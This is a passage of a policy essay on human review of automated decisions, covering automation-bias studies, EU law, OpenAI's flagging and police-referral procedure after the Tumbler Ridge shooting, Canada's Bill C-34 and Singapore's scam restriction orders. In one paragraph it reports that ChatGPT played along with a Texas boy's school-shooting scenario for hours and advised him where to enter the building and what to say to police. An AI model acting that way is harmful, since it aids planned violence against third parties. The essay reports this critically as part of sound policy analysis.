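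These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 therefore binds nobody yet, and even when it does, it may not cover many payment holds, because the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud.

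### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

All of these rules assume that a competent person who looks at a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. Automation bias makes this less likely. The EDPS suggests that reviewers may find it easier and safer to agree with a system because they feel unqualified to challenge one that handles complex data, or fear the consequences of overruling it if it later turns out to have been right.

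Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers could be more likely to miss those that remain, because someone who has rightly agreed with a system a thousand times has little reason to look closely at the next case.

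The EU's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with the kind of staff who might carry out reviews under Article 22. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Participants who received advice from a discriminatory system were as likely to follow it as those who received advice from a system designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This problem is different from automation bias, and teaching people to distrust machines would not fix it.

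In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

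A reviewer of alarms with those error rates would help little. In the earlier example of 1,094 alarms, a good reviewer raised the share of true ones from 9% to 46%. A reviewer with the least experienced radiologists' error rates would confirm about 80% of both true and false alarms, leaving the share at 9%. One with the most experienced radiologists' rates would raise it to about one in eight. These figures are only illustrative, because reading mammograms differs from checking alarms, but they show how much the benefit of review depends on the reviewer's ability to reject false alarms.

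Human review may also make decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better where humans alone had outperformed the AI. This suggests giving reviewers the questions they are better placed to answer, such as whether a customer's story makes sense, rather than having them repeat the machine's calculation.

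### Can a right to review make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks weak oversight can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make bad systems look acceptable. When critics object that an algorithm is too unreliable to use on the public, the government answers that an official will check every result. This answer weakens the objection even though the official misses most of the errors, and the agency and the software company can blame the official when something goes wrong.

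Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to show that using one is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, start from similar evidence but take no side on whether a human or a machine should make a given decision, and say they generally can't agree on that among themselves. They criticise lawmakers who add a human to fix a weakness in an algorithm as if the strengths of each would add up. They call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, from "men are better at, machines are better at". Combining a human and a machine creates new problems, because the human can slow the machine down without making it more accurate, and the machine can leave the human without the information or time to use judgement.

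Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole human-machine system, as regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. That means deciding what the human is there to do, then designing the software, training and workplace around that role. The human may be there to correct errors, take responsibility, slow the process down or treat the person affected with dignity. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate.

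The two proposals are compatible, but Green's has to come first because a well-designed review process can't justify a system that should not exist. Still, Green's evidence mostly concerns accuracy, and people may reasonably want a human to hear them out even if the error rate stays the same. Such a hearing has some value when a company has refused a loan, but little when a machine has locked a door or frozen someone's savings and the hearing never changes the result.

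### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Formal authority is also not enough if reviewers expect a reprimand each time they use it.

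The time a reviewer spends is easier to measure. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed a reviewer could finish all 1,094 alarms in 22 minutes, while a careful check would take about two weeks. An organisation that promises human review but employs too few reviewers has in effect decided to let most of its alarms stand.

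The reviewer also needs information that the machine did not have. The EDPS recommends showing operators how confident the system is and why it reached its result, but explanations alone may not help much. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American clinicians on written cases. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When the predictions came with images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9 points, and the difference could have been due to chance. A phone call to the person affected is more promising because it can provide facts that studying the model cannot, such as that a bank customer's "suspicious" new payee is their builder.

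Article 22 is weakest on independence, because the organisation reviews its own decisions, as OpenAI does when its staff look at flagged conversations. A tribunal is more independent, but few people would want to wait for a tribunal ruling to get a payment released. A company could make its reviewers more independent by having them report to a manager outside the team that runs the system, and write down their own view of a case before they see the system's decision.

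Finally, someone outside the organisation should be able to see how often reviewers reverse the system's decisions. Of the 1,094 alarms in the example, the good reviewer would reverse about 83%, while the reviewer with the same error rates as the least experienced radiologists would reverse about 20%. A low reversal rate is therefore worrying if most alarms are false, but it could be acceptable if the system is nearly always right. To tell which is the case, the organisation can give reviewers some cases whose correct answers it already knows. Airport security tests screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

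### Review before the act or after it

A review before the act can prevent a wrongful override altogether, but the danger may strike while everyone waits. The comparison is similar to the earlier threshold for overriding. Let p be the share of alarms that are true, q the chance that the harm happens before a reviewer reaches the case, H the size of that harm, and w the wrong of overriding a person just for the waiting time. Acting first and reviewing afterwards is better when

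pqH > (1 − p)w

If 9% of alarms are true, qH has to be more than about ten and a half times w to justify acting before review. Money transferred to a fraudster leaves in seconds and is rarely recovered, so q is close to 1. Holding a transfer for two hours does most customers little harm and could save someone's pension, so the bank should hold it first and review it quickly. But a reviewer should look at the case before a driver suspected of inflating fares is deactivated, because a few more days of inflated fares would do limited harm, while a few days without work could leave an innocent driver unable to pay the rent.

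The length of the wait matters on both sides, because w grows for as long as the override lasts. A hold that is easy to justify for two hours may be impossible to justify for a month. So a system that acts first should release the person automatically if no reviewer has confirmed the override by a deadline, although Article 22 does not require this.

The advantage of reviewing a decision afterwards is that the person knows about it and can supply the missing facts. But if review happens only on request, someone who is ill, confused or ashamed of having been taken in by a scammer may never ask for it, and the organisation may mistake their silence for proof that its system works.

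The dispute over the contract exception is largely about when a person must be involved in a decision. Organisations that can't use an exception must meaningfully involve a person before the decision takes effect, while those that can use one may involve a person only after a complaint. The Commission's wording on contracts would let more organisations wait for a complaint simply because it is cheaper. The Council's May draft would give them a weaker basis for doing so, since it keeps the point only in the preamble.

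## Chatbots that alert relatives or the police: review by company staff

Reviewing a decision afterwards helps only if somebody can still undo it. A bank can release a payment that it held by mistake, but a company that has told the police about a private conversation can't take the information back. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, therefore has to get its review right before it alerts anyone, and it has given that job to its own employees. The people whose conversations they read have usually chosen to confide in a chatbot and not in their family or the police, and an alert overrides that choice.

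### From the flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review procedure. Software, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), scans what users write and how they behave. When the software flags a conversation, a trained employee reads it in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The employee can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI tries to close the account immediately, and may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones.

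A few cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

When the danger is to the user, the company may turn to relatives instead. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's, and they may get a notice if the software and a reviewer detect possible signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations, and the notice contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe. That seems a sensible limit, although any notice could make things worse for a teenager whose parents are the cause of the distress. Adult users can choose their own contact. The arrangement is close to Mill's harm principle,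 since OpenAI's test for calling the police covers only harm to others and Mill never applied the principle to children.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on seriously hurting someone. If ChatGPT ends several chats this way, OpenAI may pause the account. No employee has to approve ending a chat, but the user loses only that conversation.

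### The warning that OpenAI did not pass on

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the messages described gun violence over several days and that employees who read them wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided not to. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said the activity did not appear to show an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account, and Van Rootselaar opened another.

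On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and an adult at the local secondary school, and then herself. Sixteen days later OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today, AFP reported.

OpenAI had kept the wording of the test but loosened the criteria for meeting it. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, the criteria now better account for users who plan violence but never mention its target, means or timing. The letter also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

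OpenAI said it changed its policy "several months" before the letter, which would put the changes before the shooting. It could then have reviewed the cases it had recently declined to report. OpenAI said Van Rootselaar's case would have met the new criteria, so a review might have led it to alert the police about her before February. Periodic review normally protects the person whose autonomy is being overridden, but decisions not to act can also need review.

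The requirement that a threat be imminent was always awkward for a case like this one. The attack came about eight months after the flag, so the leaders who thought it wasn't imminent were right in a narrow sense. If OpenAI would now report the same messages, its staff can no longer be taking "imminent" very literally, and the public doesn't know how they interpret the word.

The reviewers also lacked the authority to change the outcome. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. If the plaintiffs are right, an executive with reason to worry about the company's reputation overruled the people who had read the messages.

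Families and victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and teachers, pupils and others who were at the school filed 30 more in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September cases on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation. The province sued in California on 21 September, alleging negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". Privacy may have been a reason for not calling the police, but OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

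In its complaint, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province asserts that "one telephone call" to the national police could have prevented the shooting. It might have, but a call in June 2025 would have reported disturbing messages, not a crime, and nobody can know what the police would have found or done.

### The cost of a needless visit

OpenAI's main argument against reporting more people is that a surprise visit from the police is distressing, particularly for a young person and their family. According to Mint, at a meeting in the summer of 2025 the investigations team pushed to report far more than the 15 to 30 cases a year the company typically referred, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users.

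OpenAI staff had argued over a boy in Texas who asked ChatGPT after school to act out a scenario in which he shot his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT played along for hours, and advised him where to enter the building and what to say when the police came. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. That doesn't show that he was harmless or that the decision was right, because most people who pose a real risk never act on it. Notifying his parents might have been the best response, but OpenAI had not yet introduced such notices.

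There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of OpenAI sending the police to someone who posed no threat. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because the company doesn't publish the outcomes of its referrals, and officers who find no threat have little reason to announce it.

The most troubling known case is still in dispute. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is a serious flaw even if the farmer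 meant what he wrote. In the Texas case, investigators who saw only the boy's messages would not have known how many of the practical details came from the chatbot.

Other referrals look well founded. The bzh.life article *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. An employee reviewed the messages, and OpenAI told the FBI. A court later gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning a gun. The police could hardly have protected her without the tip, unless he had also told somebody else.

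The threshold formula justifies a lot of reporting. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, a referral is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 1,001. If a referral stops only one real attack in four, the threshold rises to one in 251, which still means sending the police to many harmless people for each attacker. Anyone who finds that intolerable must think that a needless visit is worse than the calculation assumes, or that the calculation leaves something out.

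If users learn that employees may call the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. A few of them might have accepted help, and their silence would also leave reviewers with fewer warnings. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, but it grows with every publicised mistake. Real attackers are so rare among hundreds of millions of users that, by the false-alarm formula, most flags will be mistakes. It makes sense to have an employee read a conversation on a slight suspicion, but to require stronger evidence before sending armed officers to somebody's home.

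### Agreeing to an alert in advance

An adult who fears a future crisis can agree to an alert beforehand. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the option on 7 May. It works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Without an acceptance the feature stays off.
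3. If the software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, and aims to finish in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without any details or transcripts of the chat.

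The user can remove or change the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw.

This arrangement is advance consent with several good safeguards. The user chooses who will hear about the crisis, knows in general terms what the message will contain, and gets a warning before anyone sends it. The warning gives them a chance to speak to the contact first, and the message may then hardly matter. A mistaken alert would usually lead to an awkward phone call from a friend, a much smaller harm than a police visit.

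The right to remove the contact at any time is harder to assess, because OpenAI does not explain what happens if a user removes the contact after the warning but before the reviewers finish. If removal stops the message, a person in crisis can cancel the arrangement in the very situation they set it up for. The notice would be closer to a default than to an override. If the message goes out anyway, the user's earlier choice takes priority over the later one, as with the gambler and the betting site. Both versions are defensible, and OpenAI could let users choose between them when they sign up. Someone who knows that they push people away when they are ill might want a removal to take effect only after 24 hours.

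Few people can benefit from the feature if they don't know about it. NPR (2026) found in September that neither its reporter nor several other existing users had received a notice about it. A colleague who created a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked the chatbot about it, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. The feature was also unavailable in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

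The company also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts. By then the person is already in crisis. They may still be able to consent, but they have lost the main advantage of deciding early. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that focus group participants who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. A single screen at sign-up would do that, and uninterested users could quickly skip it.

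Even then, the people at greatest risk might not use the feature. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, points out that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others, and somebody who believes that is unlikely to name a friend to be alerted. Lockman expects contact with real people to help in principle, but wants to see research before believing that the feature saves lives.

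### How many reviewers would it take?

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, by NPR's estimate from data that OpenAI released in autumn 2025 (0.15% of 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people). If we assume that one in 100 of them reaches a reviewer and that each review takes ten minutes, the 12,000 weekly reviews would take 2,000 hours, or the work of about 50 full-time employees. Neither assumption comes from OpenAI.

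The one-hour target makes staffing harder, because crises happen at night and at weekends. On the same assumptions, about 12 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, with more at busy times. The present load is probably much smaller, since only users with a trusted contact or a linked parent can trigger an alert to that person. But it would grow if OpenAI followed Wilcox's advice and offered the feature to everyone.

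Giving all 1.2 million people a ten-minute review would take 5,000 full-time employees. So the software has to make most of the decisions by itself, and in this example 99 out of 100 cases never reach a human. Whoever sets the software's sensitivity may have the most power in the procedure. If the sensitivity is too low, reviewers never see the people in danger, and if it is too high, they face a queue of mostly harmless conversations with less time for each, which makes automation bias more likely.

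### A ban comes with an appeal, a referral does not

A user whose account OpenAI bans can appeal. OpenAI reviews the appeal itself and can restore the account. Similarly, an adult whom the company's age-checking software mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through an outside firm.

OpenAI's published procedure includes no appeal against a police referral and no promise to tell the user about one, so a user may learn of it only when the police visit, or never. Article 22 of the GDPR would be little help in Europe because it covers only solely automated decisions, which excludes a decision that a trained employee has properly considered. Someone who is arrested or charged can mount a defense in court, but someone whom the police visit and then leave alone has no obvious way to correct what OpenAI told the police.

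Secrecy makes sense at first because a warning could prompt an attacker to act sooner or destroy evidence. But this reason weakens with time, and after a police visit the person already knows that somebody reported them. OpenAI could tell users about a referral after, say, three months, unless the police ask it to wait. Users could then send corrections, for example that the murder they described was part of a novel they were writing, and the company could pass these on to the police.

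Referrals are becoming much more common. On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 between July and September 2026, a rate of more than 800 a year and at least 27 times the old rate. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, so the company now approaches the police on its own initiative more often than governments ask it for content.

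The public can't tell from the figure of 200 whether the new threshold is a good one. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not reveal which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users and conversations they came from. OpenAI claimed that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support, one of them about the Brazilian farmer. The public would also need to know how many referrals turned out to be about harmless people, and how many cases reached the deeper investigation but were not referred.

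OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months. It has committed to including "relevant data" and anonymised examples but has not listed any statistics it will publish. Because OpenAI will choose the examples itself, they will probably be plots it stopped.

### A duty to report, or a panel to check?

Canada's justice minister threatened legislation in February, and on 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). As introduced, the bill does not require chatbot companies to report threats to the police. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to seriously harm themselves or someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Later regulations could add further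 measures.

Companies would also have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria they use for police referrals, "if any", how many referrals they make, to which agencies and in what circumstances. Because of the words "if any", a company could comply without having any criteria. The published version of this information would have to leave out the circumstances of each referral. These provisions don't require companies to report how many cases they declined to refer, even though Tumbler Ridge showed why that number matters.

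The bill does not require companies to tell chatbot users about a referral. It requires social media companies to tell users what action they took on flagged posts, but forbids them to reveal that they reported a post to the police. This ban has no time limit, so a company could not tell a user about the report even years after an investigation found nothing.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Officials quoted in CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* expected that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, so the regulator might not be in place until around the end of 2028. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled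 on 19 October, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

Luke Neilson is part of a group campaigning against the bill. In The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to send false alarms to the police to be safe. He adds that the police would then receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. This concern about privacy is a strong one, and it already applies to voluntary referrals. His prediction of false alarms seems exaggerated for this bill, which asks companies only to disclose their referral practices. But the lawsuits create much the same pressure. OpenAI faces 38 claims over a referral that it failed to make, while a harmless person whom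 it reports may never find out whom to sue. Livermore and colleagues saw the same incentive in psychiatric hospitals.

A legal duty to report threats would strengthen that incentive. Its supporters can point to child sexual abuse material, which online companies in Canada and the United States already have to report. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. But threats require a different kind of judgment, because a reviewer who reads a violent fantasy has to predict what its author will do, rather than judge what an image shows. If a duty to report threats produced even a tenth as many reports, the police would get about 12,700 in six months, compared with some 400 at the present rate. They would have to decide which to take seriously while knowing less about the conversations than OpenAI's reviewers do.

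Outside oversight looks more promising than a duty. Company staff can act quickly, which matters when a user writes that he is loading a gun, but in Van Rootselaar's case there were eight months to act. OpenAI could keep calling the police itself in emergencies and send credible but not imminent cases to an independent panel, which would have a few days to decide. The caseload is manageable, since 200 referrals in three months is about two a day. The panel should also check a sample of the cases that OpenAI decided not to refer, because the company's worst known mistake was one of those decisions.

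With a panel, even more strangers would read conversations that the user thought were private. The panel could at least read them without the user's name, and learn who the user is only after deciding that the police should know.

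## Bank accounts frozen to stop a scam: police orders in Singapore

When OpenAI refers a user to the police, officers still decide how to respond. In Singapore, the Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, also lets an officer order banks to block an innocent adult's accounts if that person is about to pay a scammer and refuses to believe it is a scam. The officer can do this without involving a court and without anyone finding that the person lacks decision-making capacity.

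The law exists because scammers seldom need to break into an account. Victims sent the money themselves in about 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026). Passwords and security codes don't stop these transfers because they only prove that the customer gave the instruction. Losses for those six months totalled S$410.6 million (about US$340 million), and victims aged 65 or over lost an average of S$42,347 each, according to Chua's *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (2026).

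### What the software does first

Banks' fraud software monitors transfers as they happen. Sun (2025), the minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* that bank staff may phone a customer about a suspicious transfer, and that cooling periods slow down some risky actions. Since October 2025, the large retail banks have also rejected digital transfers, or held them for 24 hours, if they would within a day take more than half the money out of an account holding S$50,000 or more. The 24-hour holds end without anyone having to release them.

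The police also send text messages to likely scam victims. In July and August 2026, CNA reports, they and five banks used software to send more than 3,300 alerts to over 2,700 people and disrupted more than 400 scam attempts, or roughly one for every seven people alerted. The other six must include people in no danger and people who ignored the message, but the published figures don't separate them. A rate of one in seven is good enough for a text message, which is only advice, but it is a poor basis for freezing someone's account.

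In Britain, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days while it contacts the customer or the police. The bank must normally tell the customer why. According to the law firm Ashurst, Australia is preparing a framework that will require businesses to stop transactions and suspend accounts themselves, and to notify the customers affected. A Singaporean restriction order needs a police decision, but it stops nearly all of a person's payments for a month or more, while a British delay affects one payment for a few days.

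### What an officer has to believe

LawPlayer's *Issue of restriction orders* reproduces the test in section 4 of the Act. The officer must have reason to believe that a scam victim will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash to hand over, or borrow for the scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, taking into account how long the police, relatives or others need to reduce the risk.

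"Reason to believe" is a fairly low standard of proof, and the officer applies it twice, to whether the stranger is a scammer and to whether the customer will pay him. The *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Parliament of Singapore, 2025) defines a scammer as someone whom an officer has reason to believe took part in a scam against the victim and contacted the victim remotely. An officer who is 80% sure that the stranger is a scammer, and 80% sure that the customer would then pay him, is only 64% sure that the customer will pay a scammer.

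Sun promised limits that section 4 does not require. The police would issue orders only as a last resort, after persuasion had failed, and only the director of their Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy, would approve them. If the victim knows the suspected scammer in real life, the police would act only on "clear and incontrovertible evidence". The limits are sensible, but a later government could drop them without changing section 4.

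An order normally goes to the seven largest retail banks. It stops transfers, even over the counter, as well as cash machine withdrawals and all credit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). It also blocks joint accounts, including for a spouse who has never spoken to the scammer. It doesn't cover e-wallets, remittance companies or cryptocurrency exchanges, so a victim can still send money kept there.

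A person whose account is frozen applies to the police for a fixed sum to buy groceries and collects it at a bank branch. Any further money requires proof, such as a medical bill or a rent statement. The order also stops automatic bill payments. The government wanted to exempt these payments, along with joint accounts that need every holder's approval. The banks said their systems could not easily do this, so the scope of the override depends partly on the limits of banking software.

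In March, Shanmugam (2026) said in *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* that the government would not prioritise graduated restrictions, because banks would need to make significant system changes. In September, Goh (2026) said in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that they were unnecessary for now. They still look worthwhile, because a limit of S$100 a day would let at most S$3,000 a month reach a scammer, and the person would not have to ask the police for food money.

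### Thirty days at a time

An order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it five times, by up to 30 days each, for a maximum of 180 days. They can cancel it early if the person is no longer at risk. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Public Consultation on Protection From Scams Bill* (2024) had proposed renewable 28-day orders and mentioned no maximum, so the 180-day limit was an improvement.

To extend an order, an officer only has to take the view that the police need more time to reduce the risk, according to the text of section 5 on LawPlayer. The case for an extension should actually get harder to make each time. Let p be the probability that the scam is real, L the money at stake, c the cost to the person of another 30 days of restrictions, and r the chance that those 30 days end the danger for good. If the person will otherwise pay as soon as the order lapses, an extension is worthwhile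 when

p > c / (rL)

Suppose L is S$42,347, the average loss for older victims, and the restrictions cause trouble worth S$2,000 a month. If another month of restrictions is certain to end the danger, a 5% probability of a scam is enough to justify it. If the chance of success is one in four, the threshold is 19%. After five months of failed persuasion, the chance may be one in 20, and the officer would have to be 94% sure there was a scam. The S$2,000 is invented, and it leaves out the indignity of having to ask for one's own money. But for any such figure, if the chance of success is low enough, even certainty about the scam can't justify another month.

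This is a better argument for a time limit than Sun's, which was that the government can't "handhold the victim indefinitely" and lacks the resources to try. It also shows the weakness of setting one limit for everybody, because when someone is about to lose a S$2 million home, even a small chance of success could justify a seventh month.

### Fourteen orders in nine months

The ministry expected the police to issue five to ten orders a month. By 15 February 2026 the police had issued 12, or fewer than two a month. Shanmugam told Parliament that one order had ended early because the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the full 180 days, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests.

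The total number of orders had reached 14 by 24 March, according to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026). Such a small number is consistent with the promise to use the orders only as a last resort, but it could also mean that the police are slow to find the people who need one. During the 2025 debate, Sun said that the police did not track how often they tried to talk potential victims out of paying, or how often they succeeded.

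The woman in Mothership's report received the first order. Over three or four years she sent about S$600,000, usually S$1,000 to S$5,000 at a time, to a man who claimed to be Elon Musk and used AI to appear on video calls. In April 2025 she tried to transfer S$67,000, which raised an alarm at Standard Chartered and led the police to her family. The Act was not yet in force. She kept trying to send money, including from her relatives' accounts, and planned to sell her S$2 million flat.

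The police issued the order on 10 July. One of her daughters calls it the best thing that has ever happened to the family, and says her father might not have been able to have heart surgery in January without it. The woman still doesn't believe it was a scam. Her 180 days would have ended in early January 2026, but her daughter spoke in March as if an order was still in effect. Section 4 does not forbid a new order against the same person. If the police can issue another order when the 180 days end, the limit is much weaker than it looks.

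In late 2025, months after the order, the woman was diagnosed with psychosis. The diagnosis doesn't prove that she lacked mental capacity, but the Act never required anyone to assess it. If she can't manage her money, she needs a guardian who can do it for years, because a police order is at best a temporary measure.

### She has heard the warning and still wants to pay

If instead the customer clearly has capacity, an order is soft paternalism by Feinberg's test, because someone who believes they are sending money to Elon Musk has not chosen to send it to a fraudster. Sun's two main examples fit this view well. A 64-year-old woman lost about S$400,000 to a man who said he worked on an oil rig and would marry her, and a 33-year-old man lost S$200,000 to a fake investment recommended by someone he had met on a dating site. Both ignored repeated warnings, and when they eventually accepted that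 it was a scam, they had changed their minds about the facts but still wanted the same things from their money.

The objection is that these people had already been warned. In Mill's bridge example, the passer-by had no time to warn the man crossing, whereas the police in Singapore may have warned the customer five times. An adult who hears the evidence and rejects it has made a judgement. If disbelief were enough to make a choice involuntary, the state could overrule anyone who disagreed with its experts.

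That is a serious worry, but a warning doesn't correct a mistake if the person doesn't believe it. A man who thinks a passer-by is lying about the bridge being unsafe still doesn't want to fall into the river. It matters more how sure the police can be about the disputed fact. They can establish that a man on WhatsApp is not Elon Musk, but they may find it much harder to tell a fraudulent investment from a very bad one, which an adult is entitled to make.

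The Act may also cover people who have not been deceived. A widower might tell the police that the woman he writes to is probably lying, but that her messages are worth S$500 a month to him. Section 4 could still apply, because he is going to send money to a scammer and the section does not require that he believe her story. The police say they consider whether a victim still believes the scammer, so they might not block his account. Blocking it anyway would be hard paternalism.

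Critics raised some of this before the law passed. The opposition MP Jamus Lim supported it but called it a "significant intrusion into private transactions", and the law professor Eugene Tan saw it as another sign of Singapore's "nanny state", according to TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts*. Another MP, Hazel Poa, suggested letting people opt out. Sun answered that the orders were already temporary and a last resort. Customers could be allowed to opt out in advance, which would let the widower keep his messages. The opt-out would need a delay of a month or two, because a scammer would tell the victim to use one that took effect immediately.

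Sun also argued that relatives and public funds often have to support victims afterwards. This argument about harm to others is strong when a husband's heart operation depends on the same savings, but it does little to justify an order against a single person with no dependants and a good pension.

### From victims' accounts to suspicious accounts

Parliament passed the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill on 9 September 2026, as CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* reports. It takes effect on a date the minister sets. The new powers are aimed mainly at the accounts scammers use, many of which belong to "mules", people who let scammers use their accounts or phone lines.

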